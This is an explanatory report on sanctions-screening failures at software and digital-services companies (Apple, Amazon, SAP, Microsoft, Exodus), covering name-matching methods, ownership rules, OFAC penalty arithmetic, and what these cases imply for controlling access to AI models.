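# Sanctions screening failures in software and digital services, and what they show about controlling access to AI models

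## What companies must check, and how screening works

Customer screening means checking customers against lists, places or ownership rules before and during service. Companies do it because of two bodies of law, sanctions and export controls. Sanctions ban dealings with named persons and firms, or with whole countries or regions. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs and enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.

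Software companies began sanctions screening later than banks did. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* noted a rise in cases against sellers of virtual goods and services, including a cloud software provider and a virtual currency processor. Many of these companies had not known that their users were in sanctioned places. Between 2024 and 2026, sellers of frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, had the same difficulty when they and the US government tried to exclude users by location, ownership and nationality.

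### Four kinds of restriction

A country ban applies to almost everyone in a place, whatever their name or employer. Between 2017 and 2019, Exodus, an American maker of digital asset wallet software, gave support 254 times to users who had told the company they were in Iran. OFAC treated this as a prohibited export of services, according to DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026). Country bans also change. The Trump administration lifted the comprehensive embargo on Syria in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), so blocking all Syrian users, once compulsory, may now be a company's own choice.

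US persons may not deal with the people and firms on OFAC's SDN List, wherever those people and firms are located. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2019), Apple hosted and sold apps from SIS, a Slovenian software company that OFAC had put on the list as a narcotics trafficker. Slovenia was under no embargo, and Apple could deal with other developers there.

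An ownership rule extends a ban to firms that excluded parties own, often at a threshold of 50%. For example, selling a subscription for project-management software to a construction firm is illegal if listed persons hold half of the firm's shares, even if the firm itself appears on no list. Holdings are combined, so two listed persons with 25% each are enough. The Institute for Financial Integrity points out that OFAC publishes no list of the firms this rule covers, so each seller has to identify them.

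When a listed person owns part of a firm through another firm, the size of their economic stake doesn't decide whether the ban applies. According to OFAC's *Featured FAQs*, the intermediate firm's holding counts in full if listed persons own at least 50% of the intermediate firm, and otherwise doesn't count. If a listed person owns 50% of firm A, and A owns 50% of firm B, the ban covers B, although the person's economic stake in B is only 25%. If the person instead owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B, the ban covers neither firm, although the person's stake in B is 49%.

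Export licences depend on the product as well as the customer. A maker of chip-design software might sell a basic drawing tool abroad freely, need a licence to send an advanced tool to certain countries, and need one for either tool if the buyer is on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign firms. BIS issued an ownership rule for its lists, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025 but suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a half-owned subsidiary of a firm on BIS's list does not automatically share its parent's licence requirement. A half-owned subsidiary of a firm on the SDN List, however, is automatically covered by its parent's ban. Since November 19, 2026, another BIS rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that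 provide "significant" computing to firms that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China and certain other places, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

### Four questions about a customer

The bans are strict, but OFAC does not prescribe a single way to comply. In *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, it "strongly encourages" companies to build a programme around their own risks. In practice, companies try to establish who the customer is, where they are, who owns them, and whom they are acting for.

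Identifying a customer usually starts with a name and perhaps a postal address. In name matching, software compares the customer's name with the names on a list, allowing for variations. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) calls name matching the workhorse of the trade, but says it works badly because people share names, and in ordinary life they tell one Stephen from another by stories about him. A know-your-customer (KYC) check also establishes who the customer is, usually from documents, and sometimes who owns the customer if it is a company. A passport connects a name with a birth date and a face, but it doesn't show who will be using the account next month if the holder lends or sells the password.

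To determine where a customer is, companies look at the address on the account, the country of the payment card and the internet address of the connection. The account address is whatever the customer typed. The card shows the bank's country, which may not be the customer's, because many people live abroad and keep a bank account at home or have a relative who pays. The internet address gives an estimate of where the connection comes from, but a user can change it with a VPN, which passes traffic through another computer. Some companies hold this evidence and never look at it. ShapeShift, a digital-asset exchange, had internet addresses that pointed to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria but did not screen any customers. DLA Piper reports that OFAC counted the unused data against the company, as a sign that it knew or should have known it had users in those countries.

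To find out who owns a business customer, a company checks the official register where the business is incorporated, or asks for ownership papers. These record legal title, which can hide who is really in control. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) gives two examples. A listed oligarch put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. A company that OFAC had listed for drug trafficking reincorporated under another name, with new nominal owners, and carried on the same business. A seller who searched for the new name and read the new register entry would have found nothing wrong. Counting shares is also an incomplete legal test. OFAC has treated a trust as blocked because a listed person could direct it, even without a 50% stake, and Davis Polk argues that this puts the guidance in tension with the 50% rule.

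Companies find it hardest to establish who a customer is acting for, because a customer can be real, well documented and in a permitted country and still be buying for somebody else. Companies rely on signed statements about the end user, on resale contracts, and on warning signs such as evasive answers or payment by a stranger. Signed statements are reliable only if the signer is trustworthy. The Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises bought gas from a Dubai trader who presented it as Omani and Iraqi. OFAC (2026) concluded that Adani should have recognized from red flags that the gas was Iranian, and Adani paid $275 million to settle. In other cases, the company knows who is behind the customer. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed a listed oligarch's investment through his nephew, knowing the nephew was a proxy, and OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million.

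A company that sells a program once can ask all of this before the sale and then stop. Access to an AI model is a continuing service. Customers usually build on a model through an API, the channel through which their software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Each request carries a key, a secret string of characters that belongs to an account. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer never receives the model itself. A customer may send thousands of requests a day for as long as the account is open. The provider can therefore check the customer again, watch how the account behaves and refuse the next request, which the seller of a program on a disc could not do. But the provider also has more to keep track of, because OFAC may list a customer in March whom it had not listed in January, or the customer may hand the key to someone else, and the provider goes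 on serving whoever holds it. Regulators have begun to treat remote use of computing much like delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the bureau's November rule is meant to align protections on remote access with controls on physical shipment. Whether remote use is itself an export is a separate legal question.

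### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an alert about a customer whom neither the law nor the policy excludes. A false negative is an excluded customer who triggers no alert. If staff refuse wrongly flagged customers instead of investigating the alerts, they are over-blocking, or refusing people nobody meant to exclude. OFAC publishes steps for deciding whether a match is valid, and the first is to check whether the "hit" is against the SDN List.

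Because excluded customers are rare, even fairly accurate matching software produces mostly false alarms. A hypothetical service has a million customers, of whom 20 are on the list. Its software flags 15 of the 20, and one in every 200 of the others. Staff then have to review about 5,015 alerts, of which 15 are correct, and the software misses five listed customers. Loosening the matching criteria would catch some of those five but add thousands of alerts, while tightening them would reduce the alerts but miss more listed customers.

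Better software can improve both numbers at once. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, against the usual algorithms for comparing names and addresses. On average, the models cut false positives by 92% and raised detection by 11% relative to the best of the older methods. In the invented service, that would leave about 400 false alerts, and the software would find 16 or 17 of the 20. This is a large improvement in comparing the details customers give about themselves, but it doesn't help detect a customer who gives somebody else's name.

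### How OFAC sets a penalty

A company can be penalized for a false negative even if nobody there was careless, because civil liability under US sanctions is strict, meaning it does not depend on fault. WorldECR's *OFAC: 'Strict liability applies to facilitating ransomware payments'* quotes OFAC as saying, about ransom payments to hackers, that a person may be liable "even if such person did not know or have reason to know" that the transaction was illegal. OFAC considers knowledge and care when it decides whether to act and how large a penalty to seek.

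The method stands in OFAC's enforcement guidelines, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, carries in their current form. OFAC starts from a legal maximum. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most sanctions programmes, this is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The figure dates from January 2025 and still applies, because a government shutdown left no inflation data from which to calculate a 2026 increase, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. OFAC then decides whether the case is "egregious", with most weight on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and on what its managers knew. Finally it asks whether the company reported itself. The answers fix a base penalty for each violation:

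| | Company disclosed voluntarily | OFAC learned some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, at most $188,850 | An amount from a schedule, $1,000 to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

The schedule rises with the value of the transaction, starting at $1,000 for anything worth less than $1,000. This minimum matters a great deal for sellers of cheap digital goods. Suppose a company makes 10,000 sales of a $5 app to people in a banned country, and the case is not egregious. If the company discloses the sales, the base penalty is half of their $50,000 value, or $25,000. If OFAC finds them first, it is $1,000 per sale, or $10 million. Disclosure therefore cuts the base penalty by a factor of 400, far more than the halving that lawyers usually describe, which applies to egregious cases.

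A company gets credit for disclosure only if it tells OFAC before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers the violation or a substantially similar one. It gets no credit if a bank stopped the payment and filed the report required by law. OFAC defended this exclusion against objections from banks and traders in its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), explaining that the discount exists to bring in cases it would otherwise never have learned about.

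Exodus did not disclose its 254 apparent violations to OFAC. OFAC found 12 of them egregious because support staff had recommended VPNs to users in Iran. DLA Piper reports a base penalty of $4,774,400, which equals $377,700 for each of the 12 egregious violations plus $1,000 for each of the other 242. The company settled for $3,103,360, or 65% of the base penalty, and agreed to invest $630,000 in sanctions controls.

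The reductions from base to final amount are only partly predictable. Under the guidelines, substantial cooperation without voluntary disclosure generally takes off 25% to 40%, and a first violation up to 25%. OFAC also considers whether the company stopped at once, looked for the cause, told senior management and put in better controls, but these steps have no set percentage. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 Million Penalty Shows Sanctions Dangers for Emerging Technology Companies* describes a case with a legal maximum of $19.7 billion, a figure that is a poor guide to what a company will pay. The base penalty was $99.2 million, and the company paid about 8% of it. The two stated discounts add up to 65% at most, so a good part of the reduction from the base penalty must have come from OFAC's judgement on the other factors.

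### Why settlements come years later

Exodus settled in December 2025, nearly seven years after the conduct ended in January 2019. ShapeShift's settlement in September 2025 also came nearly seven years after its apparent violations ended, in October 2018. Apple, which disclosed its own case, settled after two and a half years.

The law allows long delays between a violation and a settlement. Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) notes that companies must now keep certain records for ten years instead of five, to match the time limit for bringing many sanctions cases. A company that finds a problem has to reconstruct old transactions. OFAC generally wants a detailed report within 180 days of the first notice, according to Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026), and further questions, subpoenas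 and negotiations follow. If time runs short, OFAC may ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit. Signing counts in the company's favour, as ShapeShift did. Some cases settle sooner. Adani settled in May 2026 over purchases that had continued until June 2025.

A published case therefore often describes controls that are five or more years old, and the company may have replaced them long before publication. The published account is also OFAC's own. Under the eCFR text, a settlement is not a final finding that anyone broke the law, which is why OFAC's notices use the term "apparent violations".

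## Apple and Amazon: names and addresses that the software did not match

### Apple and SIS d.o.o.

SIS, a Slovenian software company, signed a developer agreement with Apple in July 2008. On February 24, 2015, OFAC added SIS and its director and majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, to the SDN List as part of a steroid-trafficking network. Apple checked the new names against its developer accounts the same day but found no match, and it kept hosting SIS's apps for more than two years.

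Apple's records had the company as "SIS DOO". According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), the list had it as "SIS d.o.o.", and Apple blamed its screening tool for failing to match upper and lower case. The letters d.o.o. mark a Slovenian limited liability company, so they help identify it about as much as "Ltd" does after an English name. But the official notice of the listing, OFAC's *Additional Designations, Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act* (2015), prints the name in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.", in which case only the full stops could explain the failure. OFAC's settlement notice uses both spellings.

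Apple could have found SIS in two other ways. The list gave the company's address, 19 Spruha in the town of Trzin, which Apple also had on file. Apple also held Stjepanovic's full name, because he was the "account administrator" for SIS. But Apple screened only the people it had recorded as "developers", so it never compared his name with the list.

In April 2015 SIS transferred some of its apps to a second company, formed several days after the listing. In September it agreed to transfer the rest to a third company, whose owner took over SIS's account and replaced its bank details with his own. Apple allowed all of this without staff oversight or new screening.

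Apple finally identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its screening tool. Its finance team immediately stopped payments to the SIS account, which the third company's owner was by then running, but Apple kept paying the second company for months. Screening the second company's name would not have helped, because it was not on the list. The apps were blocked property, and Apple needed to trace where they had gone.

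Apple made 47 payments for the blocked apps. Over 54 months it collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded SIS's software. Because Apple had disclosed the case and OFAC judged it non-egregious, the base penalty was half of that sum. Apple settled for $466,912, against a legal maximum of $74.3 million. Despite the small settlement, OFAC found that Apple had shown "reckless disregard" for sanctions requirements, and noted that the App Store seemed to have been SIS's main business when OFAC listed it.

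### How software scores two names

Screening software usually gives a pair of names a similarity score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Allen and Hatfield, whose tests of language models for sanctions screening appear above, treat thresholds between 80 and 95 as realistic. One of the standard scores uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other:

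similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Turning "SIS DOO" into "SIS d.o.o." takes six edits, three to make the capital letters lowercase and three to insert the full stops. The longer name has ten characters, counting the space, so the score is 40. The capitalized version, "SIS D.O.O.", differs from "SIS DOO" only by the three full stops, so it scores 70. Neither score would raise an alert at a threshold of 80.

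Another common method, Jaro-Winkler, counts the characters that two names share in roughly the same positions and adds a bonus if the names begin alike. It suits this pair better because the first four characters are identical. The capitalized version scores 94, while the lowercase version scores 79, one point below an alert threshold of 80. OFAC's free search tool uses Jaro-Winkler along with Soundex, which compares how names sound, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*. OFAC added a third algorithm in 2021. Its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) advises users to repeat any tests they ran on the old version, since the same search may now return different names.

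For SIS, the choice of method would not have mattered if the software had first converted both names to lowercase and removed the full stops. Both would then have been "sis doo", with no edits needed and a score of 100.

Programmers call this cleaning normalization, and it takes very little computing power. Allen and Hatfield found that on raw text, language models detected 40% more true matches than the older methods did. After they removed capitals and punctuation and replaced common abbreviations, such as "ltd" with "limited", the advantage fell to about 17%. More than half of the language models' gain in detection was therefore available from normalization alone. Normalization can also introduce errors. A rule that turns "St." into "Street", for example, will change "St. Mary's Lane" to "Street Mary's Lane".

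Differences in company suffixes are harder for software to handle than differences in capitalization. Apple promised to reconfigure its tool to account for the suffixes used in different countries, and one way to do that is to ignore them. But removing "d.o.o." leaves only "sis", which many unrelated firms might use. The software then needs other information to tell those firms apart, and in this case the list included an address, a registration number and a tax number.

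People's names cause more trouble, because there are often several accepted ways to write a Russian or Arabic name in Roman letters. In January 2026 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the British Treasury's counterpart to OFAC, published a £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland. The bank had opened an account for a sanctioned person in February 2023, after properly checking their identity with a British passport. According to OFSI's *Penalty Publication Notice LBG 2026* (2026), the passport's spelling differed from the sanctions list by two characters in the forename and one in the surname, all common variants in transliteration from Russian, and the passport left out the middle name. The missing middle name affects a plain edit-distance score most, because every missing letter counts as an edit.

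OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) concludes that staff need to know exactly when to pass on a suspicion and to whom, because automated screening will miss some names. It also suggests that firms facing enough risk buy enriched lists, which typically include more spellings than the official ones.

Language models ought to do well with such variants, but the best evidence for them, a 92% fall in false positives, comes from easier material and doesn't cover this case. Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because so many are phonetic transliterations. They used 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, whereas the languages that contribute the most names to OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

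### Amazon and "Yalta, Krimea"

Amazon had to screen delivery addresses as well as names. Between November 2011 and October 2018 it accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from people at the embassies of sanctioned countries, and from people on the SDN List. OFAC (2020) put the total value of these orders at about $269,000, mostly for cheap retail goods and services.

Some customers had typed the name of the banned place into the order. One address read "Yalta, Krimea", and Amazon's software flagged neither word. Catching the two words requires different methods. "Krimea" is one edit away from "Crimea", which gives a similarity score of 83, enough for an alert at a threshold of 80 but not at 85. Soundex would have missed it because a Soundex code begins with the first letter of the word, and the two spellings start with different letters. "Yalta" is too unlike "Crimea" for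 any similarity score to connect them, so the software needs a list of the towns in each banned region.

Checking addresses against a list of place names creates false alarms. For example, a rule that stops every address containing "Cuba" would stop deliveries to Cuba, Missouri. Checking the town together with the country and postcode avoids most of these errors, if customers fill in those fields correctly.

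Checking the delivery country does not catch orders for a sanctioned country's embassy abroad. Amazon processed orders for personal security products on behalf of people at the Iranian embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. Amazon could lawfully deliver to both cities, and an accurate location check would have returned Japan or Belgium. The problem was who would receive the goods, which some orders showed in the address, yet Amazon failed to stop shipments addressed to the Embassy of Iran in other countries.

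In several hundred instances, Amazon's software did not flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN List. A poor similarity formula can't explain this, because even the crudest one gives two identical names a score of 100. OFAC attributed the violations as a whole to screening that failed to "fully analyze" the relevant transaction and customer data. Most likely, the software never compared some names with the list, although OFAC did not describe the fault in enough detail to be sure.

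After the United States banned trade with Crimea, a temporary licence let companies wind down their business there, provided that they reported the transactions. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time but left out another 362. The licence therefore no longer covered those 362, and they also became apparent violations.

The legal maximum penalty was $1,038,206,212. Amazon paid $134,523, about one part in 7,700. It had disclosed the case, and OFAC considered it non-egregious. The amount was exactly half the value of the transactions, with no further reduction. The penalty was trivial for a company of Amazon's size, and the fixes almost certainly cost more. Amazon hired compliance staff, had employees and outsiders review its screening, built its own lists of risky terms, and automated updates to its records of internet addresses in sanctioned places.

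### What looser matching costs

If a threshold of 80 is too strict to match "SIS D.O.O.", a company could lower it to 70. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) describes a slider that adjusts the threshold in OFAC's own tool. The slider affects only the name field, because the tool does not apply approximate matching to the others. Most alerts are already false because so few customers are on the sanctions list, and the number of false alerts for each additional true match rises steeply as the threshold falls.

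Suppose that a service has 10 million customers, of whom 100 are on the list, and that it can run its software at three settings. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Setting | Listed customers caught | False alarm rate | False alarms | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 1,080 |
| Looser | 95 | 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| Very loose | 99 | 1% | about 100,000 | about 100,100 |

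At the looser setting, about 95 of some 10,100 alerts are correct. Moving from the strict setting to the looser one finds 15 more listed customers, with 600 additional false alarms for each. Moving from there to the very loose setting finds four more, with 22,500 additional false alarms for each. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours at the looser setting and nearly 17,000 at the very loose one. A company that skips the review and refuses everyone the software flags would, at the looser setting, turn away about 10,000 unlisted customers along with the 95 listed ones.

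Real alerts seem to be false about as often as those in the invented example. SentiLink's *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?* estimates that 98–99% of the OFAC name alerts it sampled from older screening services were false. SentiLink is a vendor criticizing its competitors, so the figure deserves some caution.

Changing the threshold can't avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed matches, because similar spelling is only a rough guide to identity. Allen and Hatfield give the test pair "NPC International" and "NVC International", which represent two different organizations. The names differ by one letter and have an edit-distance score of 94. "N.P.C. Int'l" is meant to be the same organization as "NPC International" but scores far lower on raw text. Any threshold low enough to admit the true match also admits the false one. A language model can treat "Int'l"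 as an abbreviation and the changed initial as significant, which is why it can reduce both errors at once.

The large language models were much slower than the older methods. The older methods made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds, while the language models took almost half a second for each one. At those rates, comparing one newly listed name with 10 million customers takes three minutes by the older methods and 52 days by language model, if the comparisons run one after another. OFAC can also add several names in a day, and it listed 19 people and firms on the day it listed SIS. Companies can run many comparisons in parallel, but they would still pay for millions of pointless ones, since hardly any of the customers have names remotely like the new entry.

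Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade. The system first gives each pair a quick conventional score. It dismisses pairs below 45, accepts pairs above 98 and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. In their test this cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. The saving should be much greater in practice, because they deliberately chose difficult pairs for half of their test set. But the first stage has to be reliable. Plain edit distance on uncleaned text would have given "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." a score of 40, and the system would have dismissed the pair without sending it to the language model.

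### Listed names in the App Store after 2019

In December 2025 the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit research group, published *U.S.-Sanctioned Firms Find Opening in Apple and Google App Stores*, which tested how well Apple's repairs had worked. The group's researchers downloaded the SDN List in July 2025, removed the company suffixes and used a simple script to search for each name on the public pages of the two app stores. They reviewed the results by hand and added searches in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They found 52 apps in Apple's store and 18 in Google's with connections to listed parties.

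Seven of the Apple apps displayed a name that matched the list exactly. Another 25 displayed names that differed only in punctuation, spacing, suffix or language. The Vietnam-Russia Joint Venture Bank had three apps in the store under its own name, with an extra space on each side of the hyphen. The name on an app from the International Bank of Yemen was missing one full stop from the listed version. In 2019, Apple had committed to handling these kinds of variation. Apple had approved 17 of the apps after OFAC listed the companies behind them.

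The test does not show that Apple broke the law 52 times, because the researchers worked from public pages and could not tell whether Apple held licences for any of the apps. In some cases the listed party appeared only as the copyright holder. Still, Apple and Google acted on the findings. Of the 52 apps, 17 disappeared during the research and 24 more soon after Apple received the list. Google removed 17 of its 18. A month after the 2019 settlement, Kharon's *Sanctioned Actors Offer Mobile Apps* had already reported apps from other sanctioned parties in both stores, though Kharon sells screening data and so had an interest in finding gaps.

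The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Apple may have overlooked the Yemeni bank because of the missing full stop. That may be right, but it can't explain the seven exact matches. Either Apple's tool did not compare the fields in which those names appeared, or it raised alerts that somebody dismissed, and only Apple's internal records would show which happened.

Better matching software would have fixed only some of Apple's failures. It handles differences in capitals, full stops and spaces, and spellings such as "Krimea". It should also improve on older tools when a developer's name is in another script, as with Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a sanctioned Chinese company that had four apps under its Chinese name. Edit distance, which counts the character changes between two names, is useless for comparing Chinese characters with Roman letters, so a system has to translate the name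 or store the original. But better matching would not have found Stjepanovic, whose name Apple had but did not check, or stopped the transfer of SIS's apps to a company a few weeks old. Software can check account administrators, copyright holders and new owners if the company decides to screen them.

### Okko and the missing owner

In the British case against Apple, the listed name was not in Apple's records at all. Okko, a Russian video-streaming company, sold subscriptions or other paid content through an app, and an Irish subsidiary, Apple Distribution International, paid it the revenue from a bank account in Britain. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) sets out how Okko's ownership changed in the spring of 2022:

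| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 6 | Britain lists Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which owns all of Okko |
| May 17 | Sberbank sells Okko to a Russian company, JSC New Opportunities |
| June 6 | Apple's subsidiary instructs a payment of about £356,000 to Okko |
| June 29 | Britain lists New Opportunities |
| June 30 | The bank releases the first payment, and Apple's subsidiary instructs a second, of about £279,000 |
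| July 28 | The bank releases the second payment |

The ban applied to Okko if its owner was on the British list, even if Okko itself was not. From May 17, Okko belonged to a company that Britain did not list until June 29, so even an accurate ownership check in early June would have found an unlisted owner. To notice the later listing, Apple needed the owner's name on file.

Apple had relied mainly on developers to certify their own status and on outside vendors for data on who owned whom. The vendors did not pick up the sale of Sberbank's digital businesses to New Opportunities in time. Several press articles had reported it, but OFSI understood that the vendors had not flagged those articles. Russia was also withdrawing information from its company registers in the middle of that year, which made the vendors' work harder. Apple did not ask Russian developers who their owners were, and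 OFSI concluded that this "very likely contributed" to the payments.

Apple learned of the problem after a third party raised concerns about Okko that were unrelated to British sanctions. Apple's subsidiary commissioned an outside report on Okko's ownership, and the report indicated that New Opportunities might be the owner. The subsidiary passed this on to its data vendors and disclosed the payments to OFSI in October 2022.

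OFSI accepted that the subsidiary neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the payments were illegal. It also accepted that there was very little time to cancel the first payment, and said it would have left that payment out of the case if a second had not followed. But civil liability in Britain has not depended on knowledge since June 15, 2022. OFSI reduced its starting figure of £600,000 by 35% for disclosure and settlement, which left a penalty of £390,000 for payments totaling £635,618.75. It did not penalize two payments from April 2022, worth about £1.16 million, to Okko and another company that Sberbank had owned, because they were made before the change in liability.

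The civil penalty was the third largest OFSI had imposed, according to Steptoe's *OFSI Makes First Use of New Settlement Mechanism in Apple Distribution International*. Lawyers paid more attention to OFSI's claim of authority over a foreign company based on its use of a British bank account. Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches* (2026) notes that OFSI had never made such a claim before. A software company may therefore have to screen against the sanctions list of a country where it is not incorporated and does not sell the product in question.

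Apple's subsidiary is now developing a process that will require Russian developers of paid apps to name their direct and indirect owners when they join and periodically afterwards. Developers could still lie, but truthful answers would give the company names to screen. If Apple's records had included "New Opportunities" on June 29, 2022, even a basic name search could have connected the new listing with Okko before the subsidiary ordered the second payment on June 30.

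## SAP and Microsoft: sales through resellers and subsidiaries

Apple had a contract with Okko and paid it directly, so it could at least have asked who owned Okko. Makers of business software often have no direct contact with their customers, because other companies sell for them. SAP, a German company that makes software for managing business operations, had more than 425,000 customers in over 180 countries. It reached some of them through resellers, which are independent companies that find customers, sell them licences and often help with maintenance. Microsoft sold to businesses in Russia in a similar way.

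OFAC (2023) describes how Microsoft's Russian subsidiary worked with resellers to find customers and negotiate bulk agreements. The reseller and the customer then settled the final price and signed a supply contract. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary supplied the licences and billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller collected the money from the customer. Anyone screening the Irish subsidiary's bills would have checked the reseller, not the customer. The sales staff in Russia had negotiated with the customer, but they were also trying to close the deal.

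After the sale, the customer downloaded the software directly from Microsoft, activated it with a product key and returned for updates, partly through servers in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *Sanctions-as-a-Service* describes information on US servers as the main basis for American jurisdiction in such cases. Each time the customer returned, Microsoft had another chance to notice whom it was serving, although a product key identifies a licence, not the person using it. Providers of AI models have the same difficulty identifying people who use relay services, which are unauthorised middlemen that pool accounts and resell access.

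### SAP's users in Iran

The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) counted 25,354 downloads of SAP programs, upgrades and patches to Iran between 2010 and 2017. Of these, 24,634 went through 14 foreign-registered front companies that Iranian firms controlled. Resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold these companies the licences, and the sales had no formal connection to Iran.

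The front companies bought software to install on the users' own computers, which needed regular patches. Customers paid for maintenance agreements that let them download the patches from SAP, which is why there were many more downloads than sales. The table of transactions in BIS's *Order Relating to SAP SE* lists only 21 licence sales to the 14 companies.

The remaining 720 downloads went to 31 other customers, mostly multinational companies doing lawful business elsewhere. Checking their names and owners would have turned up nothing, because SAP could legally sell to them as long as it didn't send the software to their offices in Iran.

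About 2,360 people in Iran also used SAP's cloud services. Customers in other countries bought subscriptions and gave these users access. SAP had started buying American cloud companies in 2011, including SuccessFactors, which sells personnel software, and Concur, which handles travel expenses.

SAP disclosed the Iranian sales to the Justice Department and OFAC in September 2017, and to BIS the following January. OFAC (2021) brought a narrower case than the Justice Department, covering June 2013 to January 2018. It counted 190 apparent violations worth about $3.7 million: 13 sales of licences, 169 of maintenance and eight of cloud subscriptions.

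### Microsoft's customers in Russia and Crimea

Microsoft's case involved more money and several sanctions programmes. OFAC found 1,339 apparent violations, worth $12.1 million, that took place between July 2012 and April 2019. Of these, 1,252 fell under the Ukraine-related sanctions on Russia, and most of those involved blocked Russian parties or people in Crimea. Another 54 concerned Cuba, 30 Iran and three Syria. More than 100 blocked parties benefited from the software and services, including large Russian companies that earned substantial revenue for the state.

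BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes a smaller case, involving seven sales in 2016 and 2017 that supplied software to two organisations on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. The two were FAU Glavgosekspertiza Rossii, a Russian federal institution involved in building the bridge from Russia to Crimea, and United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds the Russian navy's warships.

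### Information that nobody collected

In some of Microsoft's volume-licensing programmes, resellers did not supply complete or accurate information about the final customers, and Microsoft did not get it any other way. Better name matching, which would have helped Apple, cannot identify a sanctioned customer whose name is missing. Asking resellers for the names may not be enough, because they have a commercial reason to withhold them. The software maker could use the names to sell to those customers directly.

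Microsoft often didn't know who owned a customer, even when it knew the customer's name. Its screening missed firms owned 50% or more by parties on the SDN List, unless the firms were on the list themselves. Microsoft could have found at least some of these owners, since it did extensive ownership research after discovering the problem.

SAP needed to know who was behind the front companies it dealt with, and some of the evidence was easy to find online. According to OFAC, SAP's resellers advertised their ties with Iranian companies on their own websites, and SAP did too little research on the resellers to notice. The Justice Department also mentions posts on social networks about SAP products in Iran.

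### Information that the companies had and did not use

SAP's own auditors reported in 2006 that the company was not identifying the countries to which customers downloaded its software, and they recommended tools to do so. Audits in 2007, 2010 and 2014 found gaps again, and the Executive Board heard about the problem in 2010. The 2014 audit recommended IP geolocation, which estimates users' locations from their internet addresses.

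In July 2015, SAP began geoblocking, or refusing connections that appeared to come from embargoed places. An outside U.S. company that delivered some of SAP's downloads had been able to check locations for years but had done so only intermittently. SAP now asked it to check every transaction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this company had released 5,787 of the downloads to Iran, and SAP's own servers had released the other 19,567. The internet addresses were enough for SAP to confirm in a later investigation that users in Iran had received the software.

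Between 2011 and March 2016, whistleblowers told SAP that its software was going to Iranian front companies registered in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Malaysia. Internet addresses could not have revealed this. SAP did not investigate the reports adequately, and it confirmed the sales only when it inspected the resellers on site in late 2017.

Reviews before and after SAP bought the cloud businesses also found that they generally lacked full sanctions programmes, and that some had no sanctions controls at all. SAP let them keep operating separately and relied on a small export compliance team in the United States to bring them into compliance. The team had neither the staff nor the authority to do this. Some of the cloud businesses resisted because they thought sanctions compliance was unnecessary, and OFAC found that the team got little support when it reported the problems to SAP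 in Germany. SAP did not fix the problems properly until September 2017.

Microsoft might have a customer's name, address and tax number in different databases, but its screening system did not combine them to identify a blocked party. Many Russian and Chinese customers gave their details in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, but the system did not check for listed parties' names in those scripts. Tax numbers could have helped because they have no alternative spellings.

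Microsoft was also slow in some cases to rescreen existing customers after OFAC changed its list, so blocked customers could keep renewing and activating software. Microsoft could have corrected this on its own, unlike the missing reseller data.

### Staff and partners who wanted the sale

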